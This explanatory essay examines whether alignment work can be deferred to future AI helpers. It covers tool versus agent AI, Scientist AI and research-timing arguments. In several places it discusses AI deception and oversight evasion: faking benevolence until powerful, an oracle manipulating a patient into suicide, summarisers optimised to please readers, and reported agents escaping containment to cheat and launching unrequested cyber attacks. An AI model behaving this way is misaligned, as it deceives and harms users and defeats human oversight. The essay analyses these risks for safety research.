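# Leaving alignment problems to later AI tools: when it helps and when fast development rules it out

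## The proposal and the objection

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. A weak system's failures are usually a nuisance. If it misreads an instruction, someone notices and fixes the problem. Noticing and fixing failures gets harder once the system is better than its makers at planning, programming and persuasion, and may become impossible with a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task.

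Nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, and people disagree about how much of the problem to work on now. One proposal, deferral, is to deliberately leave many of the hard problems unsolved in the expectation that later, better AI will help solve them. The worry is that this same AI also makes the problems urgent. The disagreement goes back at least to 2011, and people in the early debate were unusually open about what each side has to believe.

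### What "Friendly AI" meant around 2012

Much of the early writing came from the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its researchers worried about an "intelligence explosion", an idea they took from the statistician I. J. Good. He argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so could design an even better one.

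MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* (2013) gives the institute's reasons for expecting trouble. A superintelligence would find very efficient ways to reach its goal, including ways its designers never imagined, and it would act on the goal as they specified it rather than as they meant it. A system told to maximise human happiness might find it easiest to rewire people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars.

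Teaching by example does not obviously help. MIRI retold a parable about researchers who trained a program to spot camouflaged tanks among trees. The program did well on photographs they had held back for testing, then did poorly on new ones. They had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the trees alone on sunny days, and the program had learned to distinguish the weather. Safety tests can also mislead, because a weak AI with almost any goal could serve that goal better by faking benevolence until it was powerful. Filters that block harmful actions have another problem, which is that humans would have to design them to stop a system that, by assumption, is better at design than they are.

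This argument relied on a thought experiment, and in 2013 no system was capable enough to test it. But one of MIRI's warnings applies directly to today's leading systems, which developers build with neural networks and reinforcement learning. MIRI wrote that an AI produced by either method would have no "slot" where designers could put a goal, and that they might find it very hard to predict what goal it would end up with.

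The hoped-for alternative was called "Friendly AI". Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, coined the term, and his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* was already describing design features for a benevolent AI in 2001. By January 2013, Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* defined it as a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI) with a positive rather than negative effect on humanity. The people in this dispute usually used AGI to mean a machine vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way, whereas readers now often take it to mean one about as capable as a person.

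*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) gave the institute's own, stricter definition, which required benevolent motivations that stay reliably stable while the AI improves itself. A self-modifying AI might make a million successive changes to its own code, the paper pointed out, and none of them could be allowed to have catastrophic effects. The paper saw some grounds for hope because an AI with good goals should tend to keep them, just as Gandhi, who does not want to kill people, would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to. The hard part was choosing the right goals in the first place. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) added that programmers would have to give the AI human goals before it improved itself beyond their control, and that it is difficult to say what humans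 want.

"Friendliness theory" was the body of knowledge that would let someone do all this. It overlaps heavily with what people now call alignment, but it was more ambitious. A Friendly AI was supposed to be good for humanity as a whole, perhaps reshaping the world on its own initiative, whereas an aligned system today means one that does what its developers and users intend.

### Karnofsky, Tallinn and the tool that makes today's work moot

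Holden Karnofsky came to the subject as a sceptical grant-maker. He ran GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and people kept asking it to evaluate the Singularity Institute. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype, thought the institute's work was important. The two talked by phone on 10 May 2011, joined by Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic. They then argued by email for six weeks and agreed to publish the result (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

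Karnofsky expected that in any field, including the study of intelligence, a human working with a computer would surpass unaided humans before a computer could do so alone. He therefore thought that better tools for thinking about AI design would probably arrive before AGI and make moot whatever the institute had worked out without them. He compared its research to designing Facebook before anyone was using the Internet.

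Tallinn replied that he put the probability of dying in an AGI disaster in double digits, which gave him the mindset of someone with a terminal disease. Even if now is not the ideal time to look for a cure, he said, doing nothing is much worse. He also compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei doubted the comparison because the institute's concepts seemed to him so vague that they might not apply to what actually happened. In Karnofsky's version, there is a bomb, none of us knows anything about bombs, and a bomb squad may or may not be on its way. He thought that people who know so little do not help the squad by thinking up suggestions for it.

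In emails with Tallinn, Karnofsky described an AI that they came to call a "Google Maps AGI". It would work out which course of action best served a user's goal, display the plan and its likely consequences, and leave the user to decide whether to act. He agreed with Tallinn that it would be enormously dangerous, since it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. But he argued that a greedy or malicious user would have no interest in Friendliness research, while a well-meaning one could use the AI to study the institute's questions and soon have all of the institute's answers "and far more".

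On 15 June he concluded more generally that anyone who tries to develop knowledge that will be useful only in the very distant future is probably wasting their time, because by then someone will have built a tool that generates the same knowledge much more efficiently. He added that anyone developing knowledge that is useless until society can build an AGI is "almost guaranteeing this situation".

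Tallinn objected that one cannot just assume the better-equipped team will exist; someone has to describe a plausible way for it to come about. Most of the developers of specialised AI he had met knew nothing about the safety problem. He also asked how far off Karnofsky thought AGI was. Tallinn believed there was at least a 10% chance that it would arrive within two decades and that its creation would be irreversible, so he thought it too risky to hold off until people were better equipped for the work.

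I think the argument for deferral depends more on Karnofsky's reply than on anything else in the exchange, though the reply is easy to overlook.

He said that Tallinn's estimate did not sound unreasonable. By "far" he had meant distance in technology rather than in years. He expected many revolutionary specialised AIs to come before AGI, even if AGI came within 20 years. For example, a "philosopher AI" with superhuman ability only in philosophy could quickly overtake the institute's existing work. His case therefore depended on useful AI tools arriving before AGI, not on AGI being a long way off.

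Tallinn then listed what Karnofsky would have to show before the Google Maps AGI could count against the institute's work:

- the first AGI is overwhelmingly likely to be of this kind;
- people are very unlikely to use it, deliberately or by accident, to create an AGI of another kind;
- the part of the program that makes predictions has no side effects on the world;
- no significant part of the institute's current work applies to such a system.

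Karnofsky believed the first point but did not accept that the burden of proof was his. Nearly all software to date had worked this way, so he expected the same of AGI by default and thought those who disagreed should explain why AGI must work differently. He thought he and Tallinn simply had different intuitions about whether people would use the system to build something more dangerous. He saw no reason to expect side effects from a calculation, and he agreed with the last point. Tallinn gave the whole scenario a probability of less than 10% because it contained "too many ANDs", and probably less than 1% after weighing other evidence. Karnofsky replied that the summary was not exactly his position, and that he thought it even more likely that specialised AI would overtake the institute's work before any AGI existed.

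A year later Karnofsky made the case to a wider public in a long critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. He first considered the alternative to waiting. Even if the institute had a formal argument that its AGI was Friendly, believed the argument was airtight, and had 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people check it before switching the AGI on, he thought the chance of a disastrous outcome would be above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

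He thought a tool could make that testing possible. In his view, a general AI that only reports its conclusions could help enough with the problem to "render any previous work on 'Friendliness theory' moot". People could examine its reasoning and predictions without fear of deliberate deception, and they could experiment safely with a set of goals before giving those goals to an agent, an AI that carries out actions itself. He thought that even tools short of general intelligence might improve people's ability to prepare for AGI so much that any earlier theory became useless. Yudkowsky disputed that a general AI that only reports its conclusions would be safe in his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*.

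Karnofsky was arguing about where donors should give, and he acknowledged that his case was not tight. But the claim applies beyond donations. If future tools will do today's safety research better and faster, much of that research can wait.

### The objection

The simplest form of the objection is that unfriendly AI may arrive before AI tools have solved the alignment problems left to them. Yudkowsky and colleagues set out the basis for this objection in 2010, two years before Karnofsky's critique. They wrote that the first AI with humanlike ability in AI research might reach superintelligence faster than researchers and policy-makers could develop adequate safety measures. They argued that by the time someone wrote the necessary software, there might be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of it. They also saw no reason to think that human intelligence was near any limit, since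 humans may be the least intelligent species capable of building a technological civilisation. But they acknowledged that progress might slow, because the easiest improvements come first and later ones may be harder to find. In *Intelligence explosion*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) likewise saw a good chance that vastly superhuman AI would follow human-level AI.

According to the Alignment Forum's entry on *differential intellectual progress*, a Friendly AI requires both AGI and Friendliness theory, while an unfriendly one may require only AGI. If AI advances without matching progress in safety, unfriendly AI therefore becomes possible first. If that happens before AI helpers have finished their work, or before anyone has put them to use, the result is foreclosure, meaning that people lose the chance to use the helpers in time.

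The two camps agreed on more than the tone of the exchange suggests. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in the same 2010 paper that it will be easier to learn how to reduce the risks as advanced AI gets closer. They concluded that people should concentrate for now on work whose benefits compound, which allows a good deal of deferral. Karnofsky conceded that AGI might come within two decades. They disagreed about whether the period of easier learning would come early enough and last long enough.

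### The argument in four premises

The proposal no longer depends on Karnofsky's particular picture of a tool. In its general form it concerns AI helpers, meaning any AI systems that do alignment or other safety work, and it runs as follows:

1. People can use AI helpers safely before they have solved the hard problems of alignment.
2. People can tell good help from bad.
3. The helpers will do alignment work far faster than people do it now.
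4. Enough time will remain between the point at which the helpers become useful and the point at which nobody can stop unaligned systems any longer.

Therefore people can leave to the helpers those problems that they need not solve first.

Karnofsky gave a reason for each premise. He expected tools to be safe because they have no goals of their own, and their help to be checkable because they display their reasoning. He expected fast progress because a team with such a tool could quickly reproduce and surpass the institute's work, and he expected enough time because he thought useful specialised systems would come well before AGI. Someone who rejects these reasons may still accept the premises for other reasons. For instance, a developer might think a helper is safe because of restrictions on what it can do, whatever its goals.

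The conclusion applies only to problems that people "need not solve first". If a helper is safe to use only after people have solved a particular problem, they cannot leave that problem to the helper.

All four premises have to be true, so Tallinn's complaint about too many ANDs applies here. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all four were true would be only about 41%. But they are not independent. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, AI that can stand in for human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months. That speed would support the third premise, but it could undercut the fourth if it also hastened the arrival of dangerous systems. Even a low combined probability would not be enough to reject the proposal, because the alternative is to solve the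 hard problems in advance with human effort alone, and Karnofsky thought the odds of that were very poor.

AI laboratories now plan to automate alignment research, which is a version of the proposal. AI systems would do much or all of the work, from ideas to experiments. In these plans, the systems are often agents that write code and run experiments themselves, whereas Karnofsky had imagined a program that reports its findings and stops.

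## What a tool-style AI is, and whether it stays one

### Reporting the best action or taking it

Karnofsky was unusually precise about his "Google Maps AGI". During the exchange with Tallinn he wrote it out as a few lines of pseudocode, which Yudkowsky reprinted in his *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. In ordinary language, the program would

1. work out what the user wants and turn that into a function U that scores outcomes;
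2. go through a list of possible actions and predict the outcome of each from a fixed set of data, D;
3. score every predicted outcome with U and keep the action with the highest score;
4. report that action to the user, broken into parts, with predictions the user can explore.

If f(a, D) is the predicted outcome of action a, the tool finds the a that maximises U(f(a, D)) and displays it. An agent finds the same a and carries it out. The two programs differ only in their last line. Karnofsky argued that programmers can choose the version that reports wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows it. Such a program might misread a question and rank a bad action first, but he saw no reason to expect it to trick anyone, because neither calculating the best action nor describing it instructs the program to bring about the best outcome.

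People often use "tool" and "oracle" interchangeably. An oracle is a system built to answer questions, and Yudkowsky treated Karnofsky's tool as one variety, a "planning Oracle". In the comments on Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents*, a critique of Karnofsky's idea, one reader proposed distinguishing the two. An oracle would have a standing goal of answering well, which could give it a motive to interfere with things outside the question, whereas a tool would rank options for one request and have no goal afterwards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned of this sort of interference, saying that an oracle might steer its users towards easy questions or make the world simpler so as to predict it better. The reader was not sure that the distinction would survive a detailed design.

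*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task. One of the services is developing new services. Together they could do anything a general superintelligence could do, without any single system pursuing its own goals across the whole range of tasks. Drexler's standard example is a superhuman translator, which might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, but whose task ends with the translated text. Optimising it for quality and efficiency concentrates its computation on that task. A service need not be a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because some services can act, as a self-driving car does. For Drexler, safety comes from bounded tasks and from keeping a system's development separate from its use.

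A route planner satisfies all of these definitions. It scores routes and shows one, and the driver decides. A chatbot asked for a research plan is harder to classify. It is a tool judged by its output, since it leaves action to people. But it has no list of scored actions and no separate reporting step for a programmer to inspect, because one neural network produces both the plan and the reasons for it. Its developers have also trained it partly on what human evaluators approve of. That comes close to an instruction to maximise a parameter, in this case the reader's reaction, so Karnofsky's reason for trusting the report does not apply.

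When a coding agent asks a person to approve every step, each step is formally a report followed by a human decision. But Armstrong pointed out that a powerful system's best plan would almost always look more like a sequence of commands to type than like "cure all diseases". Someone approving the two-hundredth command may have no idea what plan it belongs to. The system works as a tool if that person understands the steps and would refuse a bad one, but if they click "yes" each time, it is in effect an agent that acts after a short delay.

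### Yudkowsky's reply and the patient who gives up

Yudkowsky thought Karnofsky's pseudocode left out the hard parts. Even Google Maps does not check every route, because there are far too many. It searches selectively, so its answer depends on the search method as well as on how it scores routes. For general problems, he listed four components that nobody had explained how to build: one that understands what the user wants, one that predicts consequences, one that finds good plans without trying them all, and one that explains the result.

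Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to show how much the planning component might involve. He says it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves any position in at most 20. A planner that improves on human solutions to problems like this must be able to do original computer science and write its own code. Such an AI is very different from a route planner, even if it only prints text.

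He expected the main trouble to come from the explaining component. If a planner outputs a DNA sequence for a protein that is supposed to cure cancer, people may be unable to check that it will. After a dozen answers they have to take on faith, they will want to require that plans be understandable. The program must then model its user and choose what to tell them, and its choice of words becomes one more action it optimises.

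Yudkowsky illustrated this with an example he credited to the commenter Viliam_Bur. A patient asks how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible. The program replies that he cannot, that he will soon die whatever he does, and that the report is 99.999% reliable. It has predicted that he will read this and kill himself. He does, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. The forecast is also accurate, because it causes his death.

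Changing how the program scores its answers doesn't remove the problem. If it scores them by accuracy, self-fulfilling answers like this one do well. If it scores them by how good the eventual outcome is, it may tell the patient something false because believing it leads him to act usefully. If it scores them by how happy he ends up, the scoring rewards persuading him to take drugs. Yudkowsky argued that someone has to specify what counts as a good effect on the user, that the designer of an agent faces much the same problem, and that building a safe tool would therefore require nearly the same team. He did not claim that any particular failure was certain.

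Drexler has a good answer to part of this. Suppose a user follows advice a with probability p(a), the result is worth V(a) if they follow it, and things are worth V₀ if they ignore it. A system optimised for results will maximise

p(a)·V(a) + (1 − p(a))·V₀,

and whenever V(a) is above V₀ it can raise the total by making the advice more persuasive. Drexler proposed optimising for V(a) alone, the value of the result on condition that the user accepts the advice. The probability of acceptance then drops out, and manipulating the user gains nothing. A system that ranked treatments this way would never consider frightening the patient, because a frightening report is not a treatment.

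The program might still rank "die" first if the score rewards only low cost and the absence of disease. The patient would reject that option if the program described it accurately, and Armstrong's strongest objection was about that condition. He thought the ability to summarise a plan was nearly the whole problem. Training the summariser on whether readers agree with its summaries would bring back the incentive to please them. People also cannot compare several summaries and pick the best, because they do not know the plans being summarised. Toy problems and spot checks would help somewhat. He concluded that a superintelligent tool was only slightly safer than an agent.

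All of this concerns very powerful planners, but "tool AI" covers much more. Google Maps is an existing example, and it does no original computer science. Theorem-proving programs have found results that people had not, without modelling anyone's feelings. One commenter on Armstrong's essay described a mathematical oracle that receives only a set of axioms and a statement to prove, and resets after each problem. Another replied that having no information about the physical world makes a system safe but also limits its usefulness.

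Whether this saves Karnofsky's argument depends on which of his claims is in question. His general planner, which could answer all of the institute's questions and more, looks like exactly the sort of system Yudkowsky was describing, but his specialised tools need not be. Deferral can succeed with tools that are below the dangerous level of capability but still good enough to speed up alignment research a great deal. The 2012 exchange doesn't settle whether any tools could meet both conditions.

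### Why people turn tools into agents

A tool-style AI can be safe and still be outcompeted. Karnofsky thought most software works by making suggestions, and he expected AI to continue that way. Yudkowsky thought Karnofsky had noticed only the software that interacts with people. Other software acts without a user's approval, as when a computer reallocates its memory or a car changes its fuel mix.

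Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* made this a general argument, part economic and part technical. The economic part is that people want things done, and advice is only a substitute. Keeping a person in the loop also limits speed. If people take up a fraction h of the time a process needs, automating everything else can make it at most 1/h times as fast. For example, if a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, a better algorithm can at most double the system's speed. The same limit applies to tools for alignment research. If reading and judging results takes a tenth of a researcher's time, a tool that did everything else instantly would make the work ten times as fast.

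Human checking may also stop being worth much. In "advanced chess", where people play with help from programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders, but later the players mainly chose among the program's suggestions. By around 2007, according to Branwen, wins increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

Drexler disagreed about where this pressure leads. He accepted that machines would take over fast tactical decisions, such as missile guidance and trading, but he expected senior decision-makers to keep their authority over strategic ones. He argued that quality matters more than speed in strategic decisions, and that an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. He thought people could oversee AI research without slowing it, by setting objectives and monitoring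 results from outside the fast loop of experiments. This is a looser arrangement than Karnofsky's, in which a person decides on each action.

Branwen also made a technical argument that agents will be better even at pure prediction, because learning involves choices and a system that makes those choices well learns more. For example, a program that can choose its training examples will pick the ones it predicts with the least confidence. In simple cases, this reduces the number of examples needed to get the error down to ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε). For an error of one in a thousand, that means about ten examples instead of about a thousand. AlphaGo, the Go program, first learned to predict the moves in human games, which brought it to professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself and learning from the results.

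This evidence is good, but it supports a weaker claim than the slogan does. Branwen's "actions" include a network choosing which part of its input to attend to and a training program choosing which example to use next. Neither gives a system any power over the outside world, and AlphaGo's games against itself took place inside a computer. One can accept that choosing data and computations improves predictors and still deny that the best predictor needs a bank account or an internet connection. The argument is stronger where the useful information comes only from experiments in the world, as in much of science.

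Both sides have since proved partly right. The first AI systems with broad general ability were chatbots, which mostly answered questions and left people to act on the answers. This fits Karnofsky's expectation that useful tools would come first, and it would have surprised many who thought general ability required an agent. But Branwen thought the worry about goal-seeking inside a predictor was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, could play the part of an agent.

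The chatbots did not stay the main product. In February 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) described the leading companies as increasingly focused on agents that plan and act across almost every kind of task. In March 2026, *Nature* published the work on The AI Scientist, an agent that goes from an idea to a finished manuscript on its own (Vector Institute, *The AI Scientist*, 2026). One of its papers had passed peer review at a workshop. In June, ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) described research systems that form a hypothesis, run the experiment in an automated laboratory and start again from the results. Coding agents have also become more autonomous.

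Safety worries did not hold back autonomous agents much. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes an earlier prediction that society would reject such agents until they could be made safe, and concludes that it has not come true. By September 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and the lead author of the 2025 paper, was writing about agents that had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and had coordinated cyber attacks nobody had asked for (*Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*).

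The spread of agents is strong evidence for Branwen's economic argument but weaker evidence that agents are inherently more intelligent, because the leading companies have not put comparable effort into a non-agent. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Bengio attributes this to pressure on the laboratories to make immediate profits and cut costs.

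### Scientist AI, an attempt to build a predictor with no goals

Bengio leads the most developed current attempt to keep a powerful AI non-agentic. He and his co-authors proposed "Scientist AI" in 2025, and that June he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build it. LawZero had $30 million in funding, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. The proposal lists three uses: helping scientists, blocking dangerous actions by AI agents, and helping researchers build superintelligence more safely. The third is deferral to a tool, almost as Karnofsky described it.

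In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) attribute chatbots' goals to two parts of their training. Chatbots learn to imitate people, who have goals, and then developers reward them for answers that people like. The paper proposes a design that changes both parts.

An ordinary language model learns to imitate its training text, so if a web page states that a drug cures a disease, the model learns to produce sentences like that one. Scientist AI would record that a certain source made the claim on a certain date, and would treat the truth of the claim as unknown. Training would push the system to estimate how likely the claim is to be true, as part of explaining why people made it. A user could ask separately what people say about the drug and whether it works, and get different answers. The system's estimates are meant to match the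 Bayesian posterior, which is the probability an ideally consistent reasoner would give to a statement, given fixed prior beliefs and all the data.

Bengio and colleagues replace rewards with a rule they call consequence-invariance. Developers train the predictor on a fixed dataset and never reward or select it based on what happens after people read its answers. They may not even choose between two saved versions by checking which did better in use. The system can still predict the effects of its answers, but it receives no training signal for preferring one effect to another.

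Ordinary program code surrounds the predictor. People can audit this code, and it supplies whatever agency a task needs. Before releasing an answer, the code uses the predictor to estimate how much more likely a specified harm becomes if it gives the answer than if it gives none. If the increase exceeds a set threshold, the code withholds the answer.

The 2026 paper's main result is a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

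P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

All possible predictors are sorted into bands by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, with each predictor weighted by how likely it is before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. If R were one in a million and C were a hundred, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in ten thousand.

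Those numbers are only an illustration. The paper argues that R should be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, each an underestimate of risk that fits with the others. It argues that C should be small because nothing in the training rewards such a pattern. The inequality is a theorem, but the safety case also depends on C and R being small for a real neural network, which the paper argues but does not prove.

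The design also deals with the patient who gives up. In the 2025 version, the system could forecast for an imagined world in which its answers have no influence, so frightening the patient could not make the forecast come true. The 2026 version treats the release of an answer as an event whose effects the predictor can estimate. Sometimes more than one answer would prove accurate if released, perhaps both "you will die soon" and "you will recover with treatment." The surrounding code then chooses between them by explicit criteria, including safety. Someone still has to write down what counts as a better outcome, as Yudkowsky said, but the choice is in readable code rather than hidden in the predictor.

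As of mid-2026, Scientist AI has a detailed design and a formal safety argument that holds under stated assumptions. The step that separates claims from facts has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm. The bound does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the predictor, and its designers say they have only partly solved the problem of getting a model to reveal everything it knows. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the assumptions and says that agentic extensions are a current research direction. None of this shows that a predictor trained this way can keep up with agents. Bengio said at the launch that a guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. He said the aim was to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or laboratories to pay for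 training at the scale of the leading systems.

Bengio and colleagues explain that someone could easily turn even a perfect predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to reach some goal, doing that, and telling it what happened. A simple program can run this loop. Whether a tool stays a tool therefore depends on who has access to it and what they connect it to, as well as on how its developers trained it.

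### How much agency a helper can have

LawZero breaks agency into three parts, each a matter of degree: intelligence, goal-directedness, and affordances, meaning the range of things a system can do in the world. Karnofsky's distinction between reporting and executing mostly concerns affordances. The distinction is useful, but it reveals little about a chatbot that has learned to please its readers, and it groups a harmless program that tidies up files with an agent that controls a company's servers.

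Deferral can work with a helper that has some agency, but the helper's work must be good enough to use, and the helper must not be able to do serious damage by itself if its goals turn out to be wrong. The 2025 proposal lists several ways to reduce agency without removing it, such as narrowing what a system knows, limiting what it can do, and letting it plan only a short way ahead. Each probably makes the system less useful, and the loss could be large for alignment research, which requires broad knowledge and long projects.

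A research agent that runs thousands of experiments could have very little independent power if it works on an isolated computer with a small budget and a person decides what leaves the machine. A chatbot that takes no actions could have a great deal if officials or engineers routinely followed its advice without understanding it. An internet connection matters more than it may seem to because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, skilled hackers need nothing else, and the head of an organisation can now work entirely remotely. The same model can therefore be tool-style at one company but not at another.

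## Which problems can wait for better help

Alignment includes many tasks, and people need to solve some of them before they use AI helpers. The argument for deferral applies only to the rest.

Someone who is deferring a problem, rather than neglecting it, can say what help they are waiting for, roughly when it should arrive, and what they will do if it doesn't. The two can look the same from the outside, since in both cases nobody is working on the problem. A company that expects its future models to solve alignment, but has set aside no computing power for the job, is neglecting the problem.

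Deferral is also different from a pause, though both involve waiting. In a pause, developers slow or stop work on more capable AI while safety research continues. Deferral postpones some of the safety work until AI is capable enough to help with it, so it depends on AI continuing to improve. Developers could combine the two by building AI until it is a useful researcher, then stopping there and giving it the problems they had put off.

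### Ord on early and late work

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), asked when an hour of work on threats to humanity's future does the most good. His main reason for waiting was what he called nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may discover that a different risk mattered more, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation would have achieved more. She couldn't have known this when she began, but starting later would have reduced her exposure to such bad luck.

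Other kinds of work are worth more when people do them early. Correcting a field's direction sooner prevents more wasted effort, and earlier training and better organisation bring benefits for more years. Money invested at a few percent above inflation buys about twice as much labour after two or three decades. Ord thought an hour spent recruiting people might eventually produce a hundred hours of work, but he warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it collapse.

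Some research also has to happen in sequence, as a builder must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. Adding people at the end does little to speed such research up. Ord was least certain about this reason for starting early. The business examples he knew of suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most, and he did not know how to weigh that against the danger of working on the wrong problem.

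He concluded that people should start with general-purpose work, such as building the field and setting its direction, and leave most research on specific risks until later. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later, while work on growth or direction might produce ten times as much value. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible or gives a field enough academic standing to attract other researchers.

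These figures were based on a long wait. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. He therefore expected most of the AI risk to be 25 to 35 years away. Nearsightedness is much less of a problem for researchers who can experiment on systems that resemble the ones they worry about. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argued that nobody knows when AI will transform the world and that people should plan their mix of work around that uncertainty.

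### What MacAskill and Moorhouse would leave to later AI

Ord was mainly thinking about human labour. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse considered what changes when AI supplies the labour. They responded to a sceptic who thinks alignment is the only problem worth preparing for. The sceptic argues that a misaligned superintelligence will take over and nothing else will matter, whereas people can use an aligned one to solve everything else.

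MacAskill and Moorhouse accept much of this. If AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, searching for drug candidates by hand today helps only until that AI arrives, after which its output will far exceed whatever people found. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late in the process, though they would still like a few people to become experts in it.

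Their first exception is dangers that arrive before better AI help does. For example, a group of people could use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country or an AI company. A later superintelligence might be able to restore the balance of power, but the people who had seized power would control it.

In other cases, the chance to prepare for a danger passes before the danger arrives. Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now. Treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence may not speed that up much. Some deals are possible only while nobody knows who will win, because the winner will no longer have a reason to share. For example, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources after superintelligence to a 20% chance of having all of them.

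MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe early work that would make later AI help better. People can collect the data that a specialised AI will need, or turn a vague problem into well-defined questions. They can change the procurement and privacy rules that might stop officials from using advanced AI at a critical moment. When AI is advancing very fast, getting help even a few months sooner could mean having it before the problem arrives, so anyone who favours deferral should want this work done now.

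They ask which problems other than alignment people can leave to a superintelligence that is already aligned, so their discussion doesn't settle what to do about alignment itself. If people leave alignment to an AI, that AI may itself be unsafe.

### Three tests for a single problem

These arguments suggest three questions to ask about any particular problem:

1. Will later labour be much better at it?
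2. Can people use the helper safely without the solution?
3. Will the option of solving it stay open until the help arrives?

A problem can wait if the answer to all three questions is yes. If later labour will be no better, waiting won't help, though it may do no harm. If the answer to the second or third question is no, the problem has a deadline. The answers below are for five problems that people in AI safety might put off.

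| Problem | Later labour much better? | Helper safe without it? | Option stays open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the internals of one model | Yes | Usually | Yes, if someone keeps the model |
| Securing model weights | Probably | No | Not after a theft |
| Choosing what to measure as alignment | In part | No | Less so as work builds on the choice |
| Building institutions able to slow development | In part | Depends on the race | No |
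| Deciding what values a powerful AI should serve | Disputed | Only for limited helpers | Disputed |

Interpreting one model's internals means working out which parts of its neural network do what. Much of this work consists of experiments whose results people can check. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith is especially optimistic about automating research that people can evaluate by experiment or formal methods, and he would use a great deal of it to help automate the rest. Another reason to wait is that findings about one model may lose much of their value when a different model replaces it. But if developers plan to use that model as the helper and catch it lying by looking at its internals, they have to understand them first. General interpretation methods are also worth starting on early, because later researchers can apply them to new models.

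AI may not become good at every kind of research at the same time. David Africa tentatively estimated that AI would automate well-defined mathematical and theoretical work about 6 to 12 months later than experimental machine learning. He based this on benchmark scores, which go out of date quickly. This lag hardly matters if AI tools are useful for several years before they become dangerous. But if they are useful for only six months, help with theory will come too late, and human theorists should start now.

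AI will probably become very good at finding and fixing security flaws, which is a reason to leave some security work until later. But anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model if they have enough computing power. A thief could also remove the restrictions that made the model safe, and nobody can recall a stolen copy. A developer therefore needs enough security for its current model before relying on it, and can then use that model to help protect the next one. This works only if security always keeps up with what the models can do.

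Choosing what to measure is harder to postpone than it looks. Suppose a developer has thousands of AI systems doing research to raise a model's alignment score. The score might measure how often the model refuses harmful requests, or how often it behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being watched. A model could do well on one of these and badly on the other, and the AI systems will work on whichever one the developer chose. The tank-spotting program in MIRI's parable also did well on the test its makers chose, without having learned to recognize tanks. Later AI might suggest better measures, but people need some measure to decide whether that AI is safe enough to ask, so they have to make at least a provisional choice now and be willing to change it.

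Building institutions that can slow AI development is a poor problem to leave to later AI tools. AI could help draft the rules and check that people follow them, but governments that distrust one another would still have to agree to them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger, such as AI having automated half the labour of machine learning researchers, because a series of modest advances may never persuade everyone that something serious is happening. Today, machine learning researchers could also put pressure on companies by banding together and refusing to work for those that cross certain lines, but they will lose most of that influence once AI can do their jobs.

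Without such institutions, competition may push developers to use AI helpers before making them safe. If building these institutions can't wait, the other problems may not be able to wait either, because competition could leave less time to solve them.

### Wei Dai's research assistant

The cryptographer Wei Dai described how deferral could lead to a good outcome. In his "research assistant" account, an AGI project that is ahead of its competitors increases its lead by building AIs to help with safety or capabilities research. The assistants might answer questions or imitate human researchers. They could also be narrow systems that earn money to pay for computing power and more human staff.

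Dai thought this approach had easier requirements than other routes to a good outcome. The assistants need little autonomy and are relatively easy to make safe. The project needs only a small lead, and nations do not have to coordinate closely.

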